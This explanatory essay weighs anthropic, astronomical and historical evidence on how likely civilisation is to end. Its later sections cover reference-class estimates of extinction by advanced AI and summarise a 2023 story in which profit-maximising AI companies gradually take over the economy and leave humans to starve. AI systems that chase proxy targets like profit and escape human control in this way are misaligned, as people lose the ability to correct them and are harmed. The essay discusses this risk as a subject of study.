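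This is a good reply to the question of why we should count humans and not, say, mammals. It doesn't help us choose between counting years, births or hours of observation, because all three forecasts are about the end of the same species. Simpson's calculation uses births and gives a risk of global catastrophe of about 0.2 per cent a year, or 18 per cent over a century.

### What we knew before we counted

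The 1 per cent in the example came from someone who already knew the date. People estimate the risk of nuclear war from the weapons that exist now and the governments that control them. Dieks (2007), in *Reasoning about the future*, objects that such judgements already take account of our place in history, so we mustn't adjust them for it again.

To run the argument properly, you need the probability you would give to an early end if you didn't know when you lived. You might then think you were much more likely to belong to a long-lasting human race, because it would contain 1,000 times as many people. That would lower the odds of an early end from 1:99 to 1:99,000. Learning your birth rank would multiply them by 1,000, returning them to 1:99. Olum defends this way of counting, the self-indication assumption again, in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. Those who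 reject it still have to explain where they get a prior that doesn't depend on the date, since nobody has estimated these risks without knowing the date.

Dieks connects this with the puzzle of Sleeping Beauty. Researchers wake Beauty on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time, they ask her how likely it is that the coin lands heads. "Halfers" think she should say a half, and "thirders" a third. When she learns that it is Monday, the thirder's answer rises to a half and the halfer's to two thirds. But the researchers could wait until Monday evening to toss the coin, and it seems wrong to give heads a probability of two thirds before a fair coin has been tossed. Dieks argues that anyone who accepts the halfer's answer should also accept that doom is near, and that both conclusions are wrong.

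Sober objects to treating our birth dates as a random sample. Leslie answered this kind of criticism by saying that statisticians use urns to model many things that don't involve urns, such as whether a driver's twenty accidents were bad luck. Sober agrees, but argues that drivers do have tendencies to crash, while no process tends to give people random birth dates.

Sober also proposes testing Leslie's assumption on organisations. He joined a coin collectors' association as a child and the American Philosophical Association as an adult. If the assumption held for organisations, those that people join earlier in life should tend to close sooner. Sober thinks they obviously don't, but again he hasn't collected figures.

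A closer comparison would use membership numbers, since Leslie reasons from birth rank. We could ask everyone who has ever been member number 30 of a club how large the club became. Every club that got that far has exactly one such member, so the answers would show how often such clubs grow large. Having a low number would be no reason to think your own club is unusually small.

Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin make essentially this point about civilisations in *Universal Doomsday* (2013). If there are many civilisations, each has early members, and being one gives you no special reason to expect your own civilisation to be short-lived. But a milder version of the argument survives. A larger share of all people would be early members if most civilisations died young, so our being early is evidence that most do.

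Let $f$ now be the fraction of civilisations that last long, and suppose each of those has $R$ times as many people as a short-lived one. The probability that a randomly chosen person is an early member is

$$\frac{1}{1+f(R-1)}$$

If every value of $f$ is equally likely beforehand and $R$ is a million, our chance of lasting long falls from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent. With only one civilisation, it would have fallen to one in a million. The result also depends heavily on the prior. Gerig and colleagues compare two priors for the number of dangers that civilisations face. Both give almost the same chance of survival beforehand, but after the update one gives about 2 per cent and the other four in a million.

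### The Great Filter

Astronomers could have seen aliens, whereas nobody could have discovered that they hadn't been born yet. The empty sky is therefore an ordinary observation that theories about civilisations may or may not predict.

*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists the steps from dead matter to a civilisation that fills the universe. They run from a suitable star system, through reproducing molecules, cells, sex, many-celled life, animals with tools and us, to an "explosion" of colonisation. Life on Earth has generally spread wherever it could, and Hanson thinks some of our descendants would do the same even if most preferred to stay home. The colonists would visibly rearrange planets and stars. Since we see no sign of this among a billion trillion stars, at least one step must be extremely unlikely.

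We can't tell from the silence alone which step is the filter. Let $N$ be the number of suitable planets, $p$ the chance that one produces a civilisation like ours, and $q$ the chance that such a civilisation becomes visible across the universe. The expected number of visible civilisations is $Npq$. If $N$ is $10^{22}$, this is 1 when $p$ is $10^{-22}$ and $q$ is 1, and also when $p$ is $10^{-2}$ and $q$ is $10^{-20}$. In the first case we are past the filter, and in the second we are almost certain never to become visible, but the sky is equally likely to be empty in both.

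Hanson concludes that optimism about how easily life evolves conflicts with optimism about our future, so he thinks finding aliens at our level or below would be bad news. But a civilisation that fails to spread could live comfortably on one planet for a billion years, and the sky would look the same to us as if it had destroyed itself.

A civilisation might also spread without our noticing. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the evidence counts against civilisations that use the energy of whole galaxies, but doesn't rule out machines that expand quietly. Hanson thinks his conclusion relies less on extra assumptions than Gott's or Leslie's, but it still assumes that large-scale colonisation would be visible.

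The forum post *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* points out that more planets reach our stage if the filter comes after it. Anyone who uses self-indication to escape the Doomsday argument should therefore think it more likely that the filter is ahead of us.

### Why an empty sky may not be surprising

Before we look for a filter, we should ask whether we had good reason to expect other civilisations. Astronomers often estimate the number in our galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate of star formation by several fractions and by how long civilisations remain detectable. They usually use a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) show in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this can be misleading.

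"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" begins with a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has intelligent life. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1. Multiplying these guesses gives one chance in a billion per star, or 100 inhabited stars in a galaxy of 100 billion. The chance of finding that galaxy empty would be about $4\times10^{-44}$. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time. This happens because a few of the factors may happen to be very small, which makes the product tiny.

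Sandberg and colleagues did the same with the real equation. When they drew each factor at random from published estimates, there was a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. They then used their own distributions. Chemists know so little about how life begins that Sandberg and colleagues gave its rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The average number of civilisations per galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. The chance of being alone rose to 52 per cent for the galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe.

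They then took the silence into account, which raised the first figure to between 53 and 99.6 per cent and the second to between 39 and 85 per cent, depending on which evidence they used. Listening to a thousand stars and hearing nothing made very little difference. The strongest evidence was that nobody seems to have settled our part of the galaxy.

Self-destruction is a poor explanation of the silence by comparison, because it would have to happen almost without exception. If 99 per cent of civilisations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1 per cent could still fill the sky.

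Sandberg and colleagues also conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence about whether we will soon die out. It mostly lowers our estimate of whichever factor we know least about, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that $p$ is equally likely to be $10^{-11}$, $10^{-21}$, $10^{-31}$ or $10^{-41}$, that $q$ is equally likely to be 1 or 1/100, and that there are $10^{22}$ planets. An empty sky almost rules out the highest value of $p$, but raises the probability of the lower value of $q$ only from 50 to 59 per cent. If we had known that $p$ was exactly $10^{-21}$, the same empty sky would have raised that probability to over 99.99 per cent.

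Their conclusion about our future therefore depends on our ignorance about the past. They say it could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty in the early factors to less than seven orders of magnitude. Kipping's later odds of 13 to 1 for a quick origin of life narrow that uncertainty somewhat. If we had considered quick and hopelessly slow origins equally likely, those odds would cut the probability of a slow one to about 7 per cent. The silence would then count more heavily against the remaining factors, including the evolution of intelligence and our own prospects.

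### When alien life would be good news

In *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, Verendel and Häggström found that whether the discovery of alien life should worry us depends on the prior. They split $p$ into the chance $r$ that a planet produces simple life and the chance $s$ that simple life leads to a civilisation like ours. They infer from the silent sky that $rsq$ is very small.

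If they treat the three chances as independent, finding simple life elsewhere means that $r$ is probably larger, so $s$ and $q$ are probably smaller, which is Hanson's bad news. This holds with either a uniform or a log-uniform prior, and finding another civilisation at our level would be worse still. They don't much like the uniform prior, because it gives a probability of only $10^{-50}$ to $r$ being below $10^{-50}$. Life might need one long molecule to assemble by chance, so they think such small values deserve more weight.

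But the chances may not be independent. Some universes might be good at producing complexity at every level, and others bad at it. In the most extreme version, $r$, $s$ and $q$ are all equal. Finding simple life then suggests that we live in a universe that is good at producing complexity, which improves our prospects. Verendel and Häggström show that this can still happen if the prior leaves some room for unequal values.

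The discovery is good news in that it raises the expected value of $q$, but it may not be much comfort, since the silence has already made that value tiny. With $10^{22}$ planets and a log-uniform prior going down to $10^{-100}$, the expected value in the extreme version rises from about one in five billion to one in 43 million.

### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) combines the silent sky with our date in the history of the universe. In its model, some civilisations become "grabby", meaning that they expand in every direction at the same speed, visibly change the space they control, and never disappear unless another grabby civilisation displaces them. No new grabby civilisation can arise in space that another already controls.

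The universe is 13.8 billion years old, which is young compared with how long life may be possible. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some 2,000 times longer. If intelligence requires several hard steps, it is far more likely to evolve on planets that stay habitable longer. With six steps, we would be among the first 11 per cent of civilisations even if no planet stayed habitable for more than ten billion years. If planets could stay habitable for trillions of years, we would typically be in the first 1 per cent.

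Grabby aliens would make our early date less surprising. If they fill the universe soon, civilisations like ours can only arise before then, so we aren't early compared with the others that do arise.

The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues take the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth, with six as a middle value. They estimate how often grabby civilisations arise by treating our date as a typical starting date for one. They say this is legitimate even if our descendants never expand, just as an astronaut who feels able to jump 1.3 metres on a strange planet can infer that its gravity is weak without jumping.

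Hanson and colleagues infer from the silent sky that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light. Slow ones would take up large areas of our sky, but those that expand at close to the speed of light arrive soon after their light does, so anyone who could see them has probably been overrun already.

With these numbers, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand too, they will meet a grabby civilisation in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

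We can learn much less from the model about what usually happens to civilisations, because grabby ones are a minority of unknown size. If one civilisation in three becomes grabby, most of the others that have ever existed are too far away for us to know about. The chance of becoming grabby would have to be below about one in 10,000 for even one other civilisation to have existed in our galaxy so far. So the model could be right about grabby civilisations even if almost every other one destroys itself.

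### Is our early date evidence?

Friederich and Wenmackers (2023), in *The future of intelligence in the Universe*, argue that the inference from our early date fails for much the same reason as the Doomsday argument. They point out that a future takeover can't cause us to exist now, so it can't explain our date in the usual causal sense. It might still make our date more probable. If far fewer civilisations will ever arise in a grabby universe, a random one is more likely to have a place as early as ours.

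That comparison requires us to know enough about the universe to say when planets will be habitable, without yet knowing that we live 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. If we already knew that, our early date would be certain on either hypothesis, and the likelihood ratio would be 1. This is Dieks's objection to the Doomsday argument, applied to civilisations instead of people. Nobody has ever been in that state of knowledge, so it is very hard to say what prior we should have had in it.

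Friederich and Wenmackers also show that the same kind of reasoning can give the opposite result. Suppose our background knowledge leaves open whether we belong to a grabby civilisation. If such civilisations eventually fill the universe, nearly all observers will live in them, much later than now. Finding ourselves early and outside one would then be strong evidence against the grabby hypothesis.

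Hanson and colleagues avoid this result because they compare us only with other civilisations at the time they arise, and count each civilisation once, however many members it later has. This is a reasonable choice of reference class, but Friederich and Wenmackers have shown that the conclusion depends on it.

Friederich and Wenmackers also think the grabby hypothesis improbable to begin with, because it combines at least five claims. The civilisations must expand fast, last indefinitely, change their surroundings visibly, prevent others from arising, and appear at the rate the hard-steps model predicts. Each claim could be false. Intelligence may be so rare that few civilisations exist to expand, travel between galaxies may be impossible, and advanced technology may destroy everyone who develops it. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that aggressive civilisations wouldn't long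 survive their own weapons, so only peaceful ones would last long enough to colonise much of the galaxy.

Even civilisations that spread may have reasons to leave the space they occupy as it is. They could get fuel from planets without enclosing stars. A conspicuous civilisation might attract enemies or put off possible partners, and one that wants to live alongside others may let new civilisations arise in its space. Friederich and Wenmackers admit this is speculative, but think it is no more speculative than the reasons for expecting grabby aliens to be visible.

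A low prior wouldn't be enough to defeat the hypothesis. If the five claims were independent and each had a probability of 70 per cent, the probability that all were true would be 17 per cent. Suppose that half of civilisations arise as early as ours if the hypothesis is true and only 1 per cent do if it is false. The likelihood ratio of 50 would raise the probability of the hypothesis to 91 per cent. The objection about background knowledge is more serious because, if it is right, we aren't entitled to use that ratio.

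Hanson and colleagues had already partly answered some of the other objections. Most civilisations may well stay at home, but a few exceptions could still take over most of the universe. Friederich and Wenmackers accept this, and say that only a practically insurmountable obstacle would prevent it. Hanson and colleagues also consider aliens whose effects on space are too subtle for us to have noticed yet. The model still works, although we can no longer infer how fast the aliens expand. But it requires that we would notice if we were inside their territory, and we might not if they are as discreet as Friederich and Wenmackers suggest.

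Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, offers a way to reason about expanding civilisations without choosing a reference class. He uses self-indication, and asks how probable it is that anyone with exactly our evidence exists. That favours a universe in which civilisations arise often, but not so often that others would have overrun our galaxy by now. Large numbers of later observers make no difference to this calculation, so it escapes the reversal that Friederich and Wenmackers describe. If civilisations expand at speed $v$ and light travels at speed $c$, the chance that at least one is visible to us is

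$$1-\frac{v^3}{c^3}$$

This is 87.5 per cent at half the speed of light and 27 per cent at nine tenths of it. Olson takes for granted that such expansion is possible, and his answer is no more reliable than the self-indication assumption it depends on.

### Observations that would help

Waiting is a slow way to test Gott's rule or the Doomsday argument. Gott's rule gives our species only about a 0.5 per cent chance of ending in the next thousand years, so surviving that long would hardly count against it. If we are at a random place in the order of births, the total number of people ever born has a one in twenty chance of exceeding two trillion, which would take about 15,000 years to reach at the present birth rate. Records of how long other civilisations lasted, and how many people lived in them, would be much more useful.

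Evidence about the Great Filter may come sooner. Biologists might find that life on Mars began independently, or learn to make cells from simple chemicals under conditions like those on the early Earth. Either would suggest that life begins easily, so the filter comes later. How much this should worry us depends partly on whether universes that produce simple life easily also tend to produce complex life easily. The ruins of a civilisation at our level would be more direct evidence of danger ahead. *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news* (Hanson, 2021) makes an exception only for a huge civilisation, which would at least show that someone had got through the filter.

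The case for grabby aliens would be weaker if astronomers found that planets around small, long-lived stars can't support life, because our date in history would then need less explanation. Subtle grabby civilisations might show up as long circular arcs across the sky, where their territory meets untouched space. If a survey of the whole sky could detect every expanding civilisation and found none, Olson's estimate of how often they arise would fall by a factor of $c^3/v^3$, which is eight if they expand at half the speed of light.

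A radio signal from a civilisation elsewhere in our galaxy would suggest that very few civilisations ever spread far, though not what stops them. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if civilisations like the sender last a million years on average, fewer than one in ten million can become grabby for us to expect even one other in the galaxy now. Quiet expansion might have left evidence nearer to us. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* mentions a proposal by Davies and Wagner to search photographs of the Moon for alien machines. Finding one would prove that somebody had crossed interstellar space, even if its makers were long dead.

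## Do fallen societies and smaller disasters enlarge the sample?

Astronomers have found no other civilisations, so people who want more cases usually look for them on Earth. Hundreds of states and countless species have come to an end, and we have long records of smaller disasters, such as asteroid impacts and terrorist attacks. These give us real frequencies, which we can't get from our date in history or our failure to detect other civilisations. But none of these events is the end of a civilisation, so we need a reason to think their frequencies are a guide to how likely that is.

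### How long states last

In 2011 Samuel Arbesman published a study of 41 empires from between 3000 BC and AD 600. They lasted 220 years on average, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, but Elam in the Near East lasted about 1,000 years and the Yuen-Yuen of Central Asia only 30. Their lifespans roughly follow the exponential curve that Kipping and colleagues assume for civilisations. Under that curve, an empire that has lasted 200 years is no more likely to fall in the next year than one that has lasted 20.

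Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires and got a similar result. Their mean lifespan was 298 years and the median was 210, close to the 207 expected from an exponential curve with that mean. A standard statistical test showed no significant departure from the curve, though Ciliberti points out that this doesn't prove the curve is right. The test was also less likely to detect a departure because the curve's only parameter came from the same data.

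Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found instead that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its foundation and then levelled off. Their main sample was 324 states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and a second database of 291 polities showed the same pattern (Resilience, *States have a shelf life of about 200 years*, 2024). People age much more severely. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives far beyond 100, whereas a few states last many times longer than most (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, 2023).

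All three studies are compatible with a roughly constant risk after the first 200 years. They disagree about young states, and how researchers chose their cases may explain some of the disagreement. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes how Kemp compiled the main database that Scheffer and colleagues used. One of his criteria for a state was that its institutions could work without relying on the ruler's charisma. An empire that fell apart when its founder died might not qualify, and leaving out such empires would make young states look safer than they were.

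The levelling off is ambiguous too, because older states, like older groups of animals, may be the hardier ones. Each state's own risk could then keep rising with age while the average risk among the surviving states stayed flat.

Historians also have to decide what counts as one state. Arbesman's list gives Rome 400 years and Byzantium 350. Ciliberti's database combines them into a single empire that lasted more than a thousand years, but lists every Chinese dynasty separately. Elam lasts about 2,000 years in Ciliberti's data, twice as long as in Arbesman's, and Kemp leaves it out.

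Scheffer and colleagues suggest that states become less resilient as they age, perhaps because inequality grows or people exhaust the land. If so, they should take longer to recover from each shock. Resilience describes one possible example, the Pueblo maize farmers of what is now the south-western United States, who had crises in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and took longer to recover each time. But Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) reports Scheffer as saying that the data needed to check for slower recovery don't exist for most premodern states, and the survival statistics can't show why states fall.

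### From a state to a civilisation

If our civilisation faced the same risk as Ciliberti's empires, it would have about a 3.5 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years. But the same history could support the opposite conclusion, because hundreds of states ended over 5,000 years, and each time people elsewhere carried on farming, trading and writing.

People also usually survived the end of their own state. Kemp explains that an "end" in the database can be the collapse of a whole society, a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, or Rome's change from a republic to an empire. Some endings left most people better off. Resilience cites an estimate that inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three-quarters of the theoretical maximum, so many of its subjects may have had little to lose.

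States also had neighbours that could survive their fall. If ten states each have an average lifetime of 300 years and fall independently, each has a 28 per cent chance of falling within a century, but the chance that all ten do is only about three in a million. This is a good reason to expect a world of separate states to outlast any one of them.

Today's states are much less separate. A financial crisis or a new virus can reach nearly all of them within months, and a large nuclear war could damage harvests in countries that took no part in it. If states are likely to fail together, having 200 of them protects us less than the calculation suggests. But Scheffer told Resource that modern technology and economic cooperation may make societies more stable. His team left out states after 1800 partly because many still exist and partly because they work so differently. Even so, he says in a University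 of Exeter release that we can't expect modern societies to be immune to what brought down earlier ones.

That seems right, but it concerns causes more than frequencies. Soil erosion can reduce harvests in any century, and resentment of the rich can bring down a modern government as it could an ancient one. We can learn from past societies what to watch for, but it is much harder to learn how often a whole planet's civilisation ends, because none of those societies covered a planet or had weapons that could have destroyed one.

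Adding more states to the sample wouldn't help much. Suppose you think our civilisation has an even chance of lasting another thousand years, and you then give a 10 per cent probability to civilisations ending at the same rate as empires. Your estimate should fall from 50 to about 45 per cent. Studying 300,000 empires instead of a few hundred would hardly change it further, because your doubt is about whether empires are the right comparison.

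### Easter Island

People often argue from one striking example instead of statistics, most famously Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, which lies in the Pacific about 2,000 kilometres from the nearest inhabited island. Polynesians settled it around AD 1200, when it had extensive palm forests, and went on to carve hundreds of giant stone statues. By the time Dutch ships arrived on Easter Sunday 1722, the island had hardly any trees and probably about 3,000 people.

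The geographer Jared Diamond made the island famous as a case of ecological suicide in *Collapse* (2005). In his account, the islanders cut down the palms to clear fields, build canoes and move the statues, which rival chiefs made ever larger. Without trees the soil eroded and harvests fell, and without large canoes people could no longer fish far from shore. Hunger led to war and cannibalism, and the population crashed. Diamond thought that 15,000 people or more had once lived there. As evidence of the crash, he cited the number of house sites near the coast, which had fallen by about 70 per cent from its peak by the 1700s. He compared the island's isolation in the ocean with the Earth's in space, since both leave people with nowhere to flee and nobody to ask for help.

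Nobody seriously disputes that the island lost its forest. The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo have argued that this was partly caused by rats, which arrived with the settlers and ate the palm nuts. In 2024, two research teams tested the separate question of whether the population crashed.

Moreno-Mayar and colleagues, in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains were in a museum in Paris. Radiocarbon dating showed that they had lived between about 1670 and 1950. People who descend from a few survivors share more long, identical stretches of DNA, so a population crash would be detectable in the islanders' genomes. The researchers estimated from the genomes how the population had changed over time, and they simulated the effects of a severe crash in the 1600s. The genomes were consistent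 with a small group of founders whose descendants kept increasing until the 1860s, and not with the simulated crash.

The other team, Davis and colleagues, asked in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis for Rapa Nui* how many people the island could have fed. Islanders grew sweet potatoes in rock gardens, where they covered the soil with stones to keep it moist and slowly add nutrients. Earlier estimates of the gardens' total area ranged from about 4 to 21 square kilometres. The team trained a computer program on gardens they had surveyed on foot, then used it to find the rest in infrared satellite images. The total was only about 0.76 square kilometres. Gardens of that size could have fed roughly 2,000 people, or 3,000 with fish and other crops. The Dutch found about that many people, so the island may never have had a much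 larger population to lose.

Each study has weaknesses. Fifteen genomes are better at ruling out a severe crash than a moderate decline, and the islanders may have grown a good deal of food outside the rock gardens. But the methods differ so much that the same mistake is unlikely to have misled both teams. Together the studies make the crash Diamond described improbable, though they don't rule out that losing the forest harmed the islanders.

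A well-documented crash did come later, and outsiders caused it. In the 1860s slave raiders from Peru carried off many of the islanders, and smallpox killed many of those who remained. By 1877 only about 110 people were left. This undermines the comparison with the Earth, because contact with other societies nearly destroyed the islanders, and our civilisation has no known neighbours.

Even if Diamond had been right about the population, Easter Island would have been no more than an existence proof that an isolated society can ruin itself. In the same book Diamond describes Tikopia, a much smaller Pacific island where people have lived for about 3,000 years by carefully managing their gardens and limiting their numbers. Anyone who uses Easter Island to predict the fate of the Earth needs a reason for not using Tikopia. (Kemp uses neither. He excluded Easter Island, along with 29 other polities,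 because it was unclear whether they were states or when they began and ended.)

### Choosing the class

Even if we counted every available case, we would still have to decide which kind of case to count, a difficulty philosophers call the *reference class problem*. If we class our civilisation with empires, its yearly risk of ending is about one in 300. If we class it with mammal species, the risk is at most about two in a million, nearly 1,700 times lower.

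In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff estimated how likely superhuman artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction by 2070. The estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the method of choosing and combining reference classes.

One reference class consists of species that were more intelligent than those around them. About half the species of large animals died out in the millennia after humans reached their habitats, so if advanced AI affects us as humans affected those animals, our risk of extinction might be 50 per cent. But humans may be unusually destructive. There are eight living species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven haven't driven any species extinct. Dividing this risk by eight gives 6.25 per cent. If we count all 450 or so primate species as intelligent, it falls to 0.11 per cent. These estimates use the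 same fossil evidence and differ only in which species they count as intelligent.

Another class is inventions that might once have seemed capable of wiping us out. None has done so, but a record of $n$ harmless inventions doesn't prove that the next will be harmless. Freitas-Groff uses a prior that gives extra weight to risks near 0 and near 1, which leads to the formula

$$P(\text{the next one causes extinction})=\frac{1}{2n+2}$$

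This is 5 per cent if we group past inventions into nine categories, and 0.6 per cent if we count 81 inventions separately. Laplace's rule, which uses a uniform prior, would give 9 per cent for the nine categories. Freitas-Groff suggests treating such figures as a rough upper limit, because they leave out everything else we know, including how long humans have already survived.

A third class contains other threats that people have said could end humanity, such as supernovas and biological weapons. The highest estimate here is for bioterrorism, at about 1 in 90,000 a year, or 0.056 per cent over fifty years.

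| What AI is compared with | How the figure arises | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Half of large animal species died out | 50% |
| An average great ape | The same, divided by 8 | 6.25% |
| An average primate | The same, divided by 450 | 0.11% |
| A dangerous category of invention | Nine categories, no extinctions | 5% |
| A single dangerous invention | 81 inventions, no extinctions | 0.6% |
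| Bioterrorism | 1 in 90,000 a year for fifty years | 0.056% |

Averaging the classes doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which average is used. The ordinary mean of 10 per cent and 0.001 per cent is about 5 per cent, but their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1 per cent. Freitas-Groff calculated both means for the fifty-year risk and got about 4 per cent and 0.03 per cent.

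Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with its own favourite comparison. Freitas-Groff acknowledges the criticism but replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the argument at least shows which comparison someone must rely on to get a high or low number. Psychologists have also found that people usually forecast better when they start from the record of similar cases, even if those cases feel irrelevant.

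The reply is partly right. Anyone who thinks the risk is above 10 per cent now knows that they are probably treating AI as a new dominant species, and can defend that view directly. But the psychologists' evidence comes from forecasts such as how long a building project will take, where many similar projects have finished and people can find out which comparisons work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that extinction by AI has any suitable reference class. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to intelligent species and much less to past inventions. Those weights already assume a good deal about whether AI will behave more like a rival or a tool, which is mostly what people disagree about when they disagree about its danger.

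### From small disasters to large ones

The estimate for bioterrorism came from fitting a curve to smaller attacks and extending it to one that kills eight billion people. Extending a curve this way can work very well, and asteroids are the best example.

Small asteroids hit the Earth much more often than large ones, because collisions between asteroids produce many small fragments for every large one. An asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013. Asteroids a kilometre across arrive roughly once every half a million years, and ones ten kilometres across, like the one that struck when the dinosaurs died out, perhaps once every 100 million. At the same speed and density, an asteroid ten times as wide has a thousand times the mass and therefore releases a thousand times the energy.

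Scientists can check the curve at the large end too. Craters on the Earth and the Moon record big impacts, and astronomers can count large asteroids in space. They have already tracked nearly all the biggest asteroids that come near the Earth. That is why the philosopher Toby Ord, whose figures Freitas-Groff uses, estimates that the risk from an asteroid more than ten kilometres across is a hundred times lower this century than in an average century.

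The physics covers only part of what we want to know. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that we can estimate how often such an asteroid comes our way but can't reliably estimate whether people would manage to deflect it. We also can't work out from an asteroid's energy whether the survivors would rebuild.

Terrorism looks similar on a graph. Researchers who compiled more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years found that the number of deaths follows a *power law*, which means that

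$$P(\text{at least } x \text{ deaths})=C\,x^{-a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ are constants. Every time the number of deaths goes up by a factor of ten, the probability goes down by a factor of $10^a$. If $a$ were 1, attacks that killed at least 100 people would be a tenth as common as those that killed at least ten. titotal extended the fitted line to the whole human population and got a three-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction within fifty years.

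titotal doesn't recommend taking this number very seriously. The data cover about three factors of ten, from single deaths to a few thousand, and the line has to continue for seven more. If it curved downwards very slightly, the true probability could be a thousand times lower. The slope also changed during the fifty years, with the exponent varying between 1.5 and 3. Over seven factors of ten, a difference of 1.5 in the exponent changes the answer by a factor of $10^{10.5}$, or about 30 billion.

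The two estimates for terrorism can't both be right. Biological attacks are a kind of terrorist attack, so they can't be more likely to cause extinction than all terrorist attacks together. Yet the estimate for bioterrorism, 0.056 per cent over fifty years, is almost 200,000 times as high as titotal's figure for terrorism. Both come from power laws, but they differ because titotal's covers mostly bombings and shootings, which kill a limited number of people, while the other covers biological attacks, which might spread.

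With less data, the choice of curve can determine the estimate. Freitas-Groff also tried to estimate the chance of eight billion deaths from the few fatal accidents that AI systems had caused. A normal distribution gave a yearly probability of practically zero, while a Pareto distribution, a kind of power law, gave about 1 in 43,000. Neither curve passed a test of fit to the accident data, and Freitas-Groff calls such estimates very tenuous.

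We can extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones more reliably than from small terrorist attacks to large ones, because the same process produces small and large asteroids and hardly changes over thousands of years. A terrorist who wanted to kill everyone would need a different kind of weapon, such as an engineered disease, rather than a bigger bomb. Weapons also change within decades, and governments respond to large attacks by trying to prevent the next one, whereas asteroids don't react to us. We have independent evidence of very large impacts, but no attack has come close to killing a billion people. Without comparable evidence of very large attacks, data on 13,000 small attacks mainly help us predict other small ones.

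For nuclear war, there isn't even a series of small events to extrapolate from. Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities in war, both in August 1945, when only one country had them. So there are no past nuclear exchanges from which to estimate how often a small one becomes a large one.

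## What can a fable about an extinct civilisation show?

Empires have fallen and asteroids have hit the Earth, but anyone who wants to picture the end of a whole civilisation has to make one up. A good story can be more convincing than a table of fallen empires. "A Disneyland Without Children", a short story published online in 2023, is a useful example because its author also answered readers who doubted it.

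### A planet of plush toys

Two explorers, Alice and Charlie, go into orbit around a planet where grey factories cover nearly all the land. They have come to look for help because something they call the Blight is spreading through space at a third of the speed of light. Astronomers thought this planet might have intelligent life, although nobody there had answered their radio signals. Nobody answers now either. The planet has no lights, and its only remaining satellites seem dead.

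The machines still work, though. A rover drives into a factory and films an assembly line of purple plush toys with black eyes. Other factories make phones, jewellery and aeroplanes. Vehicles carry clothes between warehouses until machines recycle the clothes, and new electric cars that no one has driven also go for recycling.

The explorers eventually find a skeleton in a cave, along with a video about the planet's history. The video quotes Newton and the American Declaration of Independence, so the reader realises that the dead planet is Earth and that Alice and Charlie are aliens. Most of what follows is newspaper headlines. AI takes over office work and then management, because automated companies earn two and a half times the returns of the rest. Economic growth reaches 21 per cent a year. Campaigners try to ban AIs that maximise profit, but the companies win in court. These companies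 trade more and more with each other, and farming companies move into industries that need less land. People find it hard to book a train, start a job or get food. The last person in the video is starving despite being enormously rich on paper. Toys are still coming off the production line when the explorers leave.

The title is Bostrom's phrase. In his book *Superintelligence*, he imagines a society full of technological wonders in which nobody is conscious, so nobody benefits from them.

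The author calls the mechanism "gradual goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which people usually state as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Profit is a rough measure of whether a company makes things people want. If very capable systems pursue profit for its own sake, they may find ways to make money that don't benefit anyone. In the story, each company does whatever improves its figures, companies that hold back lose ground, and people slowly lose control of the economy that feeds them, even though no machine sets out to destroy humanity. Much of this outline comes from *What failure looks like*, an article by the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

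### Who buys the toys?

One reader thought the story far-fetched and asked who was buying all these goods, what had happened to services (which need human customers), and why shareholders hadn't sold their shares once they saw where things were going.

The author replied that the customers are other AIs. An automated furniture maker sells to an automated shop, which sells to companies whose AIs once learned to keep offices well stocked. This requires AIs that still want to do many of the particular things people trained them to do, and chains of trade that form closed loops with no people in them. The author admitted that it isn't obvious who would buy the toys. Perhaps a company earns its money some other way and spends it on toys because of an old slogan about making them fun.

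Services might have moved online, where the explorers wouldn't see them. The author conceded that, in that case, a message the explorers intercept probably shouldn't have been about furniture. Somebody else would have bought the shares. Automated companies also seemed to be making everyone richer at first, and by the time the danger was obvious, they controlled nearly everything.

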